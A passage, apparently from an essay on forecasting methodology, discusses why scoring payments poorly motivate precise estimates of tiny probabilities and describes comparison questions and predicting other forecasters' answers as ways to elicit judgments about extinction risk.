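Payment does little for very small probabilities, however. Suppose the prize is £100, less £100 times the squared error. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but writes *q* loses, on average,

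£100 × (*q* − *p*)².

Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% but carelessly writes 1% loses less than a penny. Payment therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, even for events that the organisers can score.

According to Morris, people also tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute was testing questions that ask people to compare risks, such as whether a disaster is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. A panel has time to answer several of these questions, and its organisers can check whether a member's answers contradict one another.

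The panel should ask members for their own probability of extinction without paying for it, and separately pay them to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) favour the second method in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, and argue that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save a great many lives on average. Morris suggests extending this method to policy by having two teams of forecasters each predict how the other would rank ways of reducing a risk. Legislators may find such a ranking easier to use than a probability, especially if the teams agree on the best policy but not on the size of the danger.
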